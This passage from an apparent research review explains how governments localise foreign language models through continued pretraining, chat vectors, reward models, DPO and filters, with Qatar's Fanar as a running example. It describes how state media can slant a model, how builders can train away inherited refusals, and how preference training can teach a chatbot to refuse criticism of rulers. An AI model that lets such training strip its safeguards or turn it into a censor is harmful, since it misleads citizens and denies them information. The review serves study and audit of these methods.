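| State-scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government supervises them strictly |

The gap between the last two rows is the most informative. Both versions had trained on text from the Chinese state-controlled press covering broadly the same subjects, so the scripted wording itself seems to have added to the effect. But the subjects were matched only loosely, using categories as broad as "local politics".

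Scripted text changed answers to questions about China much more than answers about other countries, and changed answers in Chinese more than in English. Among the other languages, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. The number of tokens these three share with simplified Chinese decreases in the same order. If shared tokens carry opinions between languages, giving a language many tokens of its own might make foreign opinions affect answers in that language less, and local opinions affect answers in English less. The experiment didn't test this.

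The researchers repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and reached the same main conclusions.

### How little text is enough

Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so 6,400 of them come to no more than 3.3 million tokens. The continued pretraining of Fanar used about 50,000 times as many. By the $6ND$ rule, the run needed about $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which a single Nvidia A100 chip could do in roughly an hour. (The larger figure of 64,000 doesn't mean 64,000 separate articles. Each news collection held 41,517, so the training must have cut up long articles or repeated some.)

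The 80% figure measures how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable to Beijing, not by how much, so a model that was very slightly more favourable every time would score 100%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer by itself, and the scripted text again produced the most favourable answers. Part of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind, since ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable. The effect of state scripting is therefore the difference between the model trained on scripted text and the one trained on ordinary web pages, which is smaller than the difference between 80% and 50%.

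Training on a national corpus differs from this experiment in nearly every important way. The researchers trained the model on each kind of text separately, without replaying earlier training data, at a constant learning rate and immediately before chat training. Llama 2 was also so weak in Chinese that there were few existing opinions in that language to overwrite.

A ministry's corpus might hold 100 billion tokens, including novels, court rulings and opposition newspapers as well as the government's articles. If 1.64% of it were state-scripted, as in the Chinese pages of CulturaX, that would be 1.6 billion tokens, or 500 times the amount that slanted Llama 2. But training on the other 98% would also change the model, in other ways. Nearly every national corpus has more than enough scripted text to slant a model if the absolute amount matters most, but many have too little if the share matters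 most. The Llama 2 experiment doesn't show which matters more, because the share was 100% in every version.

Commercial models train on mixed text, and Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in five of them: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, even though the state phrases were harder to predict from their openings. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test on current models, which completed the phrases at much higher rates.

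So state text leaves traces even when a company mixes it with trillions of other tokens. But a model can recite a slogan without adopting the values it expresses, and the researchers had picked the phrases a model would be most likely to memorize.

Their comparison of languages bears more directly on opinions. People who compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. When AI models did the judging, the figure ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus, though Opus was judging its own answers. This pattern is consistent with state media in the mixed training data affecting the answers. But Chinese and English text differ in many other ways, and nobody outside the companies can retrain the model without state media to check.

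### Restoring the ability to chat

After continued pretraining, the ministry still has to teach the model to chat. It can do its own post-training or borrow the maker's.

A ministry that does its own post-training controls the example answers, and it doesn't need many to produce a model that replies to questions. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, 6,706 pairs were enough, and the political shift remained after training on them. The shift was smaller when the researchers translated the same pairs into Chinese. They don't establish why, but training in Chinese may overwrite more of what the model has just learned in Chinese. A ministry that translates foreign instructions into its own language, which is a cheap way to get a set, could therefore lose some of what the local text had taught, even if the instructions have nothing to do with politics.

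*Value Drifts* found that training on example answers can also change a model's opinions outright. If local text has given the model a slant that a ministry doesn't want, the ministry can still use example answers to train against that slant.

The borrowed route is the chat vector, the difference between the maker's instruct and pretrained weights. *Chat Vector* (2023) takes this difference from Meta's Llama 2 and adds it to a model that has been through continued pretraining, in place of both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The addition takes minutes. (Any tokens the builder added to the vocabulary have no counterpart in the maker's weights, so the vector can't change their rows.) Putting the maker's instruct weights first in the sum shows what the builder gets:

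$$\theta_{\text{national}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + (\theta_{\text{continued}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}})$$

The resulting model is the maker's finished chatbot plus the changes from continued pretraining. A builder who started from the pretrained checkpoint to avoid the maker's policies on sensitive subjects has therefore added those policies back at the end.

The method is meant to pass on the maker's training. The subtitle of *Chat Vector* includes the phrase "Model Alignment in New Languages", and alignment in this sense covers refusing requests that the maker considers harmful. The subtraction can't separate Meta's training in politeness and formatting from its training in refusal, because the difference in weights contains both.

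How strongly a refusal returns depends on how the effects of the maker's chat training and the continued pretraining on local text combine. When both changes to the model are small, their effects on its output roughly add up. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of refusing some question are −3 in the pretrained checkpoint, which is a 5% chance. If the chat training adds 5 and the local text subtracts 0.5, the national model ends at 1.5 and refuses 82% of the time. Ordinary local text is unlikely to cancel a refusal because it would have to greatly reduce the odds of that particular refusal, and newspapers contain few examples of a chatbot answering a delicate question. A long run of continued pretraining can also change the weights so much that the effects no longer add up, and the vector may then restore both chat ability and refusals imperfectly.

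The refusals that return do not necessarily match any country's values. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism of governments. On average, they refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about five freer ones, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, in Fortune. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every protest flyer requested about Donald Trump, King Charles and Turkey's president, but refused every one about Xi Jinping and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

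Thailand's government might be content with a model that refuses to criticize the king. A Taiwanese builder who chose an American model to avoid Chinese censorship could be surprised that it won't criticize Xi. The test is small, with only five requests per leader, but a chat vector from this model would probably carry some of these refusals into a derivative.

*Chat Vector* found that fine-tuning the model before adding the vector gave the best performance. For removing refusals, adding the vector first makes more sense, because the builder can then see which refusals have returned and train against them. Scaling the vector down, say by half, would also weaken the refusals, but it would weaken the chat ability the builder wants.

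### Comparing a national model with its base

None of these experiments can show whether continued pretraining changed the values of a particular national model, such as Indonesia's Sahabat-AI or Poland's PLLuM. The model's builders could find out, because they have the weights from every stage. They would put the same questions to the foreign pretrained checkpoint, the model after continued pretraining, the finished national model and the foreign maker's instruct checkpoint. A change in the answers between the first two would come from the local text, while a change that appeared only in the finished model would come from the chat training. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared Bielik with Gemma and Qwen, but that comparison can't separate these causes because models from different makers differ at every stage.

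Better fluency can look like a change in values on a survey. A base model that is weak in Indonesian gives inconsistent answers that average near the middle of the scale. After continued pretraining, it understands the questions better and answers more consistently, so its average can move even if its underlying leaning hasn't changed. Waight and colleagues' version with ordinary web pages is a useful control for this. A national builder could create a similar control by training a second copy of its model on local text without the newspapers and political pages.

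Asking the questions in English as well provides another check, because the base model already understands English. If the English answers about the country also change, better Indonesian can't fully explain the change. If they don't, the training text may still have had an effect, since the shift in Waight and colleagues' experiment was weaker in English.

Higher scores on tests of local knowledge wouldn't show whether continued pretraining had changed a model's values. A model can learn the correct order of a Javanese wedding ceremony and still give a young couple the same advice an American website would.

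The direction of any political shift probably depends on how free the country's press is. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models about 37 countries, including Indonesia, Poland and Japan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press is less free, the models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Where it is freest, they were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly more critical in the national one. The pattern mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English in the comparison. It generally disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, so the national languages don't simply make a model more positive about everything. When Messing repeated the study with current models, the correlation between press freedom and the extra favourability in the national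 language was −0.89.

Those models are not national models, and a correlation across countries can have other causes. But a national builder would draw on much the same web pages in each language as their makers do. So continued pretraining on Vietnamese web text would probably make a foreign model more favourable to Vietnam's government, while Norwegian text might make it slightly more critical of Norway's.

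## Local preference data and reward models

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same question and which one people prefer, a comparison it would rarely find in newspapers and books. Suppose a 24-year-old asks a ministry's chatbot whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. One answer tells her the decision is hers alone, and another suggests she win her parents over first. Training the chatbot on thousands of annotators' choices between answers like these can change how it answers such questions.

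### How a choice becomes a training signal

Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, a reward model outputs a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. Builders usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

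Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 0.5 gives 62% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores to the annotators' choices, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the preference data, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The reinforcement learning that follows usually includes a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from the model it started as.

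DPO instead lowers this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives the whole answer. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy.

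Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Values of −1 and −6 give the same loss as any other pair with that difference, so DPO can lower its loss while making the answer local people prefer less likely.

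### Why the result stays near its starting point

In theory, both methods lead to the same place. For a reward $r$, the best possible trained model is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give this formula with $\beta$ defined the other way up.

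The starting checkpoint's probabilities remain a factor in the formula. Suppose that 1% of a foreign checkpoint's answers advise the young woman to win her parents over, and 99% tell her to decide alone. Local annotators prefer the first answer, and its reward is 0.5 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies its odds by $e^5 \approx 148$, so the model then gives it 60% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds rise only 2.7-fold, and the model still gives that answer less than 3% of the time.

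Lowering $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, including in unwanted ways such as exploiting errors in the scores. The ministry can instead change the reference model. If its staff first run supervised fine-tuning on their own example answers, DPO starts from a model that already reflects some of their choices, whereas applying DPO directly to Google's instruct checkpoint keeps the result close to Google's chatbot.

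### The reward model's own values

A reward model is a retrained language model, so a ministry without its own base model usually builds its reward model on a foreign one too. Christian and colleagues tested what reward models inherit from their base models by using ten leading ones, built on Llama or Gemma, to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

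One developer trained reward models on Gemma and Llama with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". Among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models, an average of five were about relationships and none about individual achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained checkpoints, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

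One-word answers are very unlike the advice a citizen would ask for, and the average differences were moderate. But local annotators clearly can't be sure that the reward model will reflect only their preferences.

The base model also affects which languages a reward model handles well. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared scores across languages and found that a reward model built on Qwen was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. The paper attributes this to pretraining data but doesn't prove it. A ministry can't rely on leaderboards to avoid such problems, because *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that a reward model's benchmark rank didn't predict its gender or occupational bias.

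### Translated pairs and borrowed judges

Hiring native annotators is slow and expensive, so many builders translate an English dataset, which keeps the original annotators' choices between answers. If an American annotator preferred telling the young woman to decide for herself, a reward model trained on the Arabic translation learns the same preference. The translated dataset also keeps the original questions, which may include many about college roommates and none about dowries.

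Builders can also ask another language model to choose between answers. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) casts doubt on this method. It used PRISM, a dataset of human preferences from many countries, to study the internal activity of Llama 3.2 1B. In the pretrained checkpoint, this activity differed between chosen and rejected answers, but the difference was much weaker or absent after Meta's post-training. The paper concludes that models trained on one set of preferences are unfit to judge another. That is a lot to infer from a model with one billion weights, and a larger model given a good description of the culture might do better.

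*AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early project that used a borrowed judge. The team, from universities in Shenzhen and Saudi Arabia, adapted Llama 2 with a reward model meant to respect Arab culture and values. They first continued pretraining the 7-billion-weight version on 30 billion tokens, 19.2 billion of them Arabic. They then fine-tuned it on Arabic questions from Quora, with answers written by GPT-4.

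For the reward model, the team sampled pairs of answers to 40,000 Quora questions and asked GPT-4 which was better. GPT-4's choice sometimes depended on which answer came first, so they asked again with the order switched and kept the 12,000 pairs where its choice stayed the same. They added 12,000 pairs from public datasets. Human and GPT-4 judgements of 800 examples had a correlation of 0.84.

The supposedly local preferences were therefore mostly those of an American model answering in Arabic. The team had some reason to think this would work. When asked in English whether a woman may confess her love to a man, GPT-4 replied that social norms had evolved, but in Arabic it replied that Islam doesn't necessarily forbid it, provided she does so modestly. However, treating Arabic as a sign that the user is Muslim misidentifies millions of Arab Christians, and the public in Arab countries didn't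 choose that rule.

The team tested the result on more than 8,000 yes-or-no questions about Arab culture, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written:

| Stage | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, pretrained | 51.4% | 65.7% |
| After continued pretraining | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 42.5% | 74.2% |
| After training with the reward model | 69.5% | 75.0% |

Huang and colleagues attribute a 27-point gain in the smaller model's score to the reward-model stage. But that gain mostly restored what the model had lost in supervised fine-tuning, and the larger model's final score was slightly below its score after continued pretraining. The comparison is rough because the first two rows come from tests with worked examples in the prompt. In this project, continued pretraining on Arabic text probably raised the score more than the reward model did.

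The example answers also affected the score. Adding ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, lowered one test version's score from 50.5% to 38.6%. The team suspected that Western values in ShareGPT caused the drop.

### What native judges add

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with 31,700 answers. Native speakers rated answers from nine models on a scale of 1 to 10 for how well each fitted the expectations of people from their culture. The researchers paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one and used these pairs for DPO. The training set was small, with 1,513 Chinese, 644 Arabic and 757 Japanese questions.

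They tested the trained models on 150 new questions per culture, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with a human reference. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native annotators. The researchers also trained the same models on other preference data, which allows a comparison for Chinese:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
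| None | 3.78 | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.53 |
| CARE: native judges, cultural questions | 4.89 | 6.90 | 7.61 | 3.61 |
| UltraFeedback: translated from English | 4.16 | 6.38 | 7.55 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca: translated from English | 3.26 | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3: human judges, general questions | 3.28 | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.69 |

The last row, HelpSteer3, is the most useful for a ministry. Humans judged its Chinese answers, which were not translated from English, yet training on them lowered three of the four scores. The questions also have to be about the country. Translated data wasn't always worse. For Llama in Arabic, translated UltraFeedback gave almost the same result as CARE.

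Guo and colleagues conclude that models with existing knowledge of a culture benefit more from preference training. Mistral barely improved in Chinese or Japanese, which fits that conclusion. Llama's results don't fit it, because Llama started well behind Gemma and Qwen in all three cultures and gained the most in each.

The Japanese results show the limits of preference training without local text. This training raised Llama's score from 2.63 to 3.11. Swallow, a version of Llama that other researchers had further pretrained and fine-tuned on Japanese text, scored 5.69 before the same preference training and 6.01 after it.

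CARE mostly measures cultural knowledge. A typical question in its opinion category is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. The team deliberately left out contentious subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, and this helps explain why its annotators agreed so closely. High scores don't show that a model would give a Chinese, Arab or Japanese answer about divorce.

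### From survey answers to preference pairs

Values surveys cover topics such as divorce and reach a representative sample of a country's population. But they record points on a scale, as *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) notes, whereas preference training normally needs pairs of answers. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to convert survey responses into such pairs.

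One preference dataset draws on the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, with 100 representative respondents from each of 20 countries. It uses 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and leaves out questions about facts and personal habits. GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek-V3.2 used each respondent's profile and survey answers to write everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that matched the person's values and one that didn't. The dataset contains about 500,000 pairs of replies, all in English.

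Foreign models wrote these pairs, but the survey respondents determined which reply won. When the researchers gave the models invented characters instead of survey answers, training on the resulting pairs reduced the error for India by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number of survey-based pairs.

In the main test, the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of five countries. They gave each copy 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of cultural values among managers in 62 societies, and compared its answers with the profile of the country it was trained for. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Simply telling the model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%.

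Human evaluators also noticed the change. When asked which of two answers was more typical of their country, they favoured the trained model over the original with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The researchers used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the difference would be harder to notice in ordinary use.

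More than 70% of the original error remained in every country. The trained models also differed from one another far less than the countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, compared with 30% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. This would be expected if DPO kept every copy close to the same American chatbot, but Agarwal and colleagues cite other work showing that preference training generally makes a model's answers less varied.

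### How far the new values reach

The gains from training on survey-based pairs carried over to subjects the survey didn't directly cover. The GLOBE dilemmas include workplace questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit, and the Llama copies improved on seven of the nine dimensions. A likely reason, based on *Value Drifts*, is that preference training changes values when the two answers in a pair clearly differ in values, as PLURAL's pairs do by design. CARE's trained models also improved on most of the outside tests of cultural knowledge, except for an Arabic exam-style test.

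The average error on gender equality hardly changed, and the error on concern for other people's welfare grew. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Meta's safety training makes it harder to train the model to endorse unequal rights for men and women. If so, a government that wants a more conservative model would have to change some American values that preference pairs barely affect. Starting from the pretrained checkpoint might make this easier, but their main experiment used only the instruct version.

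It is much less clear whether the change holds in another language. Guo and colleagues trained and tested models in each culture's own language, and compared answers in English only for untrained models. PLURAL has the opposite gap, because all its pairs are in English but an Indian user may ask in Hindi. In the earlier experiment with Chinese state media, a shift learned from Chinese text was weaker in English, and the effect of preference training might also weaken in another language.

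Both projects also scored one answer at a time. After twenty exchanges, the earlier conversation strongly influences what a model writes next, so training on single answers does little to prepare it for long conversations. The chatbot might give the young woman locally typical advice at first, then revert to the foreign model's advice as she argues. The ministry would need test conversations in which users push back. It could also train the model on such conversations. Abbas and colleagues already use logs from Fanar's live service to guide its cultural preference training.

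### When citizens disagree

A national average can hide a deep split in opinion, and preference training can remove that split from a model's answers. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, as if everyone shared the same taste and disagreement were only noise. If 62% of annotators prefer the advice about winning over the parents, that answer scores 0.5 higher. Suppose a model starts out giving both answers equally often. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would give the majority's answer 99% of the time at the theoretical optimum. It would reproduce the 62% only with $\beta$ at 1.

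In practice, training usually stops short of that optimum, but it still moves the model toward it. PLURAL's data preserves much of the disagreement among respondents within a country. Its tests compare the trained model with the country's average, so they don't measure whether the model retains that disagreement.

The choice of annotators matters just as much. CARE's main ratings came from two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators, all university students or graduates. Such annotators can agree with one another but disagree with farmers or pensioners, and DPO would learn whatever preferences they share. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO learned annotators' shared biases in every setting tested, including biases about length and formatting.

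*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Deepak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training reward models to represent different communities without favouring any of them too strongly. Across seven countries, the method improved the reward model for minority preferences by up to 7 points over the baseline. A government would still have to decide which communities to count. If it divided its citizens by region but not by religion, for example, the balanced result would still ignore a religious minority.

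Representing survey responses faithfully can mean training a model on objectionable values. If respondents say that men have more right to a job than women, or that bribery is justifiable, PLURAL contains pairs that teach a model to agree. PLURAL explicitly leaves it to others to decide what to do about such values. A ministry has to make that decision itself, because survey results show which values people hold, not which ones a model should adopt.

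### The censor's toolkit

A ministry can teach a chatbot to respect grandparents by collecting pairs of answers in which annotators prefer the respectful one, and it can use the same method to protect the president by collecting pairs in which they reject the critical one. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that because of this kind of overlap, alignment researchers are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". Whoever selects the annotators, writes their instructions and trains the reward model can decide which opinions the chatbot expresses, and better methods make that control more reliable.

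China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Ball and Hackemann accept that societies draw the limits of free speech differently. They count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users. By that standard, a model may advise users to respect their parents, but training it to refuse to discuss a massacre is misuse.

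One possible response is to stop alignment research. Supporters can argue that adults should decide what to read, and that ways around a model's restrictions protect people under repressive governments. Ball and Hackemann reject stopping because unaligned models have contributed to suicides and could help criminals, and because more autonomous systems will need stronger safeguards.

Ball and Hackemann argue that legal protection depends on a strong rule of law and on the ability to inspect models, including foreign ones. This is their reply to those who might call the danger exaggerated because courts in democracies protect free speech. They don't directly rebut the related objection that governments can simply ban models they dislike. But people know that something is missing when a model is banned, whereas a chatbot's learned praise for the president may look like an ordinary answer.

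They focus on the companies that make the original models, reasoning that those who retrain them have fewer resources and less reach. They also note that others can often undo post-training. But they underestimate governments. Guo and colleagues shifted a model's answers with fewer than 2,000 questions per language on a machine with eight older chips, and a state can put its chatbot in every school. Citizens who reach the model only through a government website can't undo its post-training.

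Ball and Hackemann recommend independent audits, competition between models and public tests for censorship. Preference data would be a good place for auditors to start, because anyone who knows the language can read the pairs of answers. An auditor could search for the president's name and count how often the critical answer was preferred.

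## System prompts and filters around an unchanged model

A ministry can also leave a foreign model's weights unchanged and change only its inputs and outputs. This costs far less than training, and it is the only option with a closed model, whose weights the ministry never receives. But the opinions the model learned in training remain, so the system prompt and filters have to correct for them in every conversation.

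### One question through six layers

Abbas and colleagues give an example from the logs of Fanar's live service. A user writes in Arabic that their parents disapprove of their lifestyle, and asks whether to keep away from them. In a fully wrapped system, this question passes through six layers.

Fanar's input filter checks each prompt first. It compares the prompt with a blocklist and analyses its meaning, to catch attempts to manipulate the model. A question about parents should pass both checks.

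A router then chooses the component to answer. Fanar sends religious questions to Fanar-Sadiq, a separate component with nine handlers for tasks such as finding Quran verses, explaining Islamic law and calculating inheritance shares. On 705 real questions, its classifier chose the right handler 90.1% of the time. Duties to parents are a religious matter for many Muslims, so a small change in how this user words the question might determine whether they get general advice or a ruling with citations.

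Retrieval adds passages from approved documents to the prompt. A collection that contains only sermons on obedience will lead to different advice from one that also contains a family counsellor's guide. The ministry chooses the collection, but the passages added to the prompt also depend on the search model. For Islamic content, Fanar uses Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

A system prompt gives a model standing instructions. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) used one in *FanarGuard* to generate training examples. It told the model to respect the region's family values and social norms in its answers, without explicitly mentioning that it was representing them.

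In the logged example, the model then answers that the user may set boundaries or keep away to protect their mental health, and owes nobody access to their life. Finally, Fanar's output filter, FanarGuard, checks the answer and labels it safe but culturally misaligned. The system replaces answers that fail the check with a safe response.

| Layer | What it can change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
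| Input filter | Whether the model receives the question | Answers to every question that passes |
| Router | Which component answers | How that component answers |
| Retrieval | The facts and quotations in the prompt | How the model interprets them |
| System prompt | Tone, viewpoint and subjects to avoid | Knowledge, and habits that training has made strong |
| Model | The wording and content of the answer | Its own weights |
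| Output filter | Whether the user sees the answer | What the model would write next time |

A filter can only remove answers. If a base model refuses to discuss a topic the ministry wants discussed, the ministry has to route the question to another model or write the answer itself.

### Asking a model to answer as a local

The easiest way to change a model's viewpoint is to name the country in the prompt. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) includes a template that instructs the model to answer from the perspective of values widely shared in a given culture, while avoiding stereotypes.

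*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) made this method well known. When the prompt didn't name a country, five OpenAI models gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to local survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, but didn't help for the rest.

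*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and thirteen countries. It compared four kinds of prompt. The first asked the question in the local language without naming a country. The other three also stated that the user was from the country, asked the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

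Their score is the fall in distance from local opinion, $d(B,H) - d(R,H)$, where $B$ is the model's ordinary answer in English, $R$ its answer to the new prompt and $H$ the spread of answers in the survey. Dividing by $d(B,H)$ gives the share of the original gap that each prompt closed:

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
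| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

The researchers compared a single answer with a population's spread of answers, so no prompt could have closed the gap completely. Even allowing for that, the effects are small. The last column matters least to a ministry, because a model can predict what most Egyptians would say and still give an Egyptian user American advice.

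The country prompts did worst for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's predictions moved away from local opinion in all three. The prompts worked best for Jordan, and well for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models roughly represent cultures that differ sharply from the English-speaking default, but represent small differences between similar countries poorly.

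The improvement was also concentrated in a few subjects. All four models moved strongly towards local opinion on religion but did badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated this trust in India, underestimated it in China, and overestimated optimism about science in Argentina and Colombia. A country prompt may therefore make a chatbot's answers about religion fit the country better without improving its answers about courts or elections.

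In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on ten countries. Country prompts did relatively well for the United Kingdom and significantly worse for countries with less presence in training data, such as Ghana. This is compatible with Wedgwood and colleagues' result, because they measured the improvement from prompting, while Abels and colleagues measured the error that remained. A model starts close to British opinion, so a prompt can improve its answers only a little. The model can move a long way towards Ghanaian opinion and still end up further off.

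Larger models didn't clearly respond better to country prompts. The answers also varied much less than those of real people, so a country prompt tends to produce the answers of one typical citizen. Abels and colleagues got better results by describing real respondents' values in words, such as their views on religion and authority. Once these descriptions were in the prompt, adding the nationality made only a modest difference. This suggests that a ministry should write out the values it wants instead of just naming the country, although the test covered survey answers, not advice.

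Software can also search for better prompt wording. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used a program that rewrites prompts to bring a model's answers closer to survey results, and it beat handwritten prompts in most settings. But a good score on a questionnaire may not carry over to conversation. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that a model can answer differently when forced to pick from a list than when answering in its own words.

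### How FanarGuard scores an answer

FanarGuard reads a question together with an answer, and gives the answer two scores from 1 to 5, $\hat h$ for harmlessness and $\hat c$ for cultural alignment. An operator can set a separate threshold for each and block an answer when

$$\hat h < \tau_h \quad \text{or} \quad \hat c < \tau_c$$

The Fanar team made the version in use from Gemma 3 4B by continuing its pretraining, adding a layer that outputs the two numbers, and training the result on scored examples.

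To decide what counts as culturally misaligned, Fatehkia and colleagues started with logged answers that Fanar's users had flagged and expanded them into a list of 27 topics, including polygamy, inheritance, abortion, apostasy and stem cell research. The list doesn't include criticism of Qatar's rulers. They looked for points where Arab and Western answers differ sharply and deliberately ignored differences among Arab societies, so the same standard applies to a secular Tunisian and a conservative Saudi.

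Language models wrote 22,264 questions on these topics. Other models answered them under one of two system prompts, one asking for Arab and Middle Eastern values and the other for Western liberal ones. This produced about 134,000 examples in English, which the team translated with Google Translate because chatbots often refuse to translate harmful text. Human checkers rated a sample of the translations 4.49 out of 5 on average, though one translation had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". The team also added public safety data, including examples that another model had selected as culturally relevant.

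Four foreign models (two versions of Qwen, Gemma 2 and Cohere's Command R+) then scored the answers, and no human scored the training data. The team averaged the four scores for harmlessness but kept the lowest for culture, so a low score from one model is enough to mark an answer as culturally misaligned. For example, an answer with cultural scores of 5, 4, 4 and 2 would be labelled 2, although its average is 3.75.

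The instructions to these models matter as much as the choice of models. The instructions give a cultural score of 3 to an answer that balances conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms". With a threshold just above 3, a filter that had learned this rule perfectly would block even-handed answers about inheritance or apostasy. The harmlessness instructions also count disrespect for Arab culture and Islamic values as harmful, so the filter still takes some account of culture when an operator switches off the cultural threshold.

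The 468,000 question-and-answer pairs in the headline figure include those held back for validation and testing. About 374,000 were for training.

### How accurate the filter is

To test the cultural score, the team collected 1,448 answers to 1,008 questions, most of them from users' complaints, and had three bilingual people rate each answer.

| Scorer | Average error, in points | Agreement with human ratings |
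|---|---|---|
| One human rater, against the other two | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| FanarGuard | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
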